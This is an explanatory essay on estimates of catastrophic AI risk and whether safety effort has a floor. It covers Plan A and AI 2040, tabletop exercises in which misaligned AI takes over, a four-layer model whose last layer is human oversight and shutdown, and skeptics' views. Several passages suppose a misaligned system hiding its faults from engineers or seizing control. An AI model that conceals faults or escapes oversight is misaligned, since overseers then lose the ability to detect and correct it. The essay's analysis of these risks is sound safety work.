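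Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. According to the episode's summary, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan, and he and his co-authors see only a 5 to 20% chance that anything like the plan will happen.

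The team expects much less from a short delay. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" when a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and willing to use much of that lead for safety. Kokotajlo says months may be too few because developers might have to stop several times and restart training with a different design, and some failures might stay hidden until it was too late to fix them.

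Like Greenblatt's 7%, the 15% is not a floor. Kokotajlo thinks that if the plan failed, the most likely cause would be regulators wrongly approving a dangerous system, probably in the early years when they had little experience. The next most worrying possibility is that the agreement collapses. Better regulators and a stronger agreement could reduce both risks.

A longer delay would not necessarily keep lowering the risk, however. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives several reasons:

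- The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have.
- A country might hide about 1.5% of its chips and secretly build a dangerous system, which could take somewhat more than a decade.
- Cheaper computing would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would continue in the meantime.

In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project puts the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. If it began in 2029 and had the same chance of failing each year, that chance would be about 6%, and only one in five such agreements would last 25 years. Total risk could fall with the first decade of delay and rise after that. The lowest level it reached would be a practical floor set by politics, which a more durable agreement would lower.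 Kokotajlo would consider advocating a complete shutdown if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

The project has also played out such scenarios in about 100 exercises, with people acting as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. In one that ended badly, governments limited computing power but did not require transparency. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but they can't measure the risk, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned.

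Some critics think regulation would achieve very little. One commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if the major labs continue roughly as they are now, even under close public scrutiny. This is close to saying that the floor is very high, but only for the labs' current approach. The commenter would let a few researchers with different methods continue.

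### Four ways humanity might survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, split the question into four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
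- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each layer succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. The last column below uses only alignment and oversight, so it shows the risk once powerful AI exists.

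| Person | t | c | a | o | Risk overall | Risk if powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The pessimist's probability of failure for each of the four layers is nine times the strong optimist's, so their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that powerful AI will never exist needs to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total below 5%.

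The last column matters more than the overall risk for judging whether there is a floor, because only alignment and oversight can protect people while labs keep building more powerful AI. A technical plateau does not depend on safety work, and a ban means labs stop building. The strong optimist's overall risk of 1 in 10,000 is so low mainly because it includes a 99% chance that powerful AI never arrives.

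The layers may also fail together, as similar safeguards do. If whatever makes alignment fail also makes AI harder to monitor, the moderate optimist's 50% chance that oversight works is too high. Lowering it to 20% raises the overall risk from 6.25% to 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can work indefinitely, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and new AI abilities will sometimes exceed what existing safeguards can handle. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which tiny risks accumulate. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to 26% over 3,000 years, and keeping the total below 5% would require a risk of less than about 1 in 58,000 a year. This accumulation is a reason to demand very low yearly risk, but it does not show that yearly risk has a floor.

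Their argument about incentives is a better reason to expect a plateau. If developers had perfectly safe systems, they would be tempted to trade a little control for a lot of power, and would keep doing so. Better safety methods would then lead to more capable AI instead of lower risk. This floor would be practical rather than irreducible, since developers could choose to keep the safety gains.

Preventing an accident could even increase the total risk. In an example from the same paper, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. The paper does not conclude that people should allow such accidents, because they do harm and may not lead to a ban. But the example shows that making one lab safer may not reduce the total risk if the lab's success encourages everyone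 to keep going.

### People who expect ordinary engineering to be enough

Some people put the risk very low because they doubt that extremely powerful AI will arrive soon. Joshua Saxe, one of the critics mentioned in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, points to radiologists, whom AI did not replace as some had predicted. Others have argued that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Kokotajlo replies that AI has overcome almost every specific barrier that skeptics have named. These arguments are about inherent risk, so they are of little use in estimating how far safety effort can lower it.

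Other skeptics expect AI to become very capable but think normal engineering will keep it safe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. He compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable through gradual improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who decline to give a probability, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, leaving time to adapt familiar safeguards.

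These skeptics expect safety effort to reduce the risk greatly, and the aviation record shows that this is possible. They disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about whether dangerous failures will be visible while they are still small. Engineers can learn from a jet engine that breaks in a test, but a misaligned system might hide its faults.

### What the estimates can and cannot show

The estimates that compare different levels of effort all imply that effort matters a great deal.

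| Source | With less effort | With more effort | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 75% | 7% | 11-fold |
| Shlegeris | 10–20% | 1% (a target) | 10- to 20-fold |
| Kokotajlo | over 50% | about 15% | over 3-fold |
| MIRI's engineer | 5% (from a survey) | 0.005–0.05% | 100- to 1,000-fold |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they cover different outcomes and kinds of effort. None of these people estimates how much the risk would fall if the most ambitious plan were twice as ambitious. That estimate would show whether they believe there is a floor.

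The agreement among these four opinions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Shlegeris and Greenblatt have worked together on alignment plans, and Greenblatt also worked on *AI 2040*.

Nobody has been able to check the estimates against outcomes either. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Kokotajlo also has a strong record, but those forecasts could be checked within a few years. If governments never adopt Plan A, nobody will learn whether 7% was right. Even if they adopt it and humanity survives, survival would fit an estimate of 1% or 30% almost as well.

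The percentages also cover a whole transition to advanced AI, so they are not hazard rates. If five labs work for ten years under Plan A, a total risk of 7% spread evenly over 50 lab-years is

1 − (1 − 0.07)^(1/50) ≈ 0.15% per lab-year

The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time, though, because much of it may come in the few months when labs first build superintelligence or hand research over to AI.
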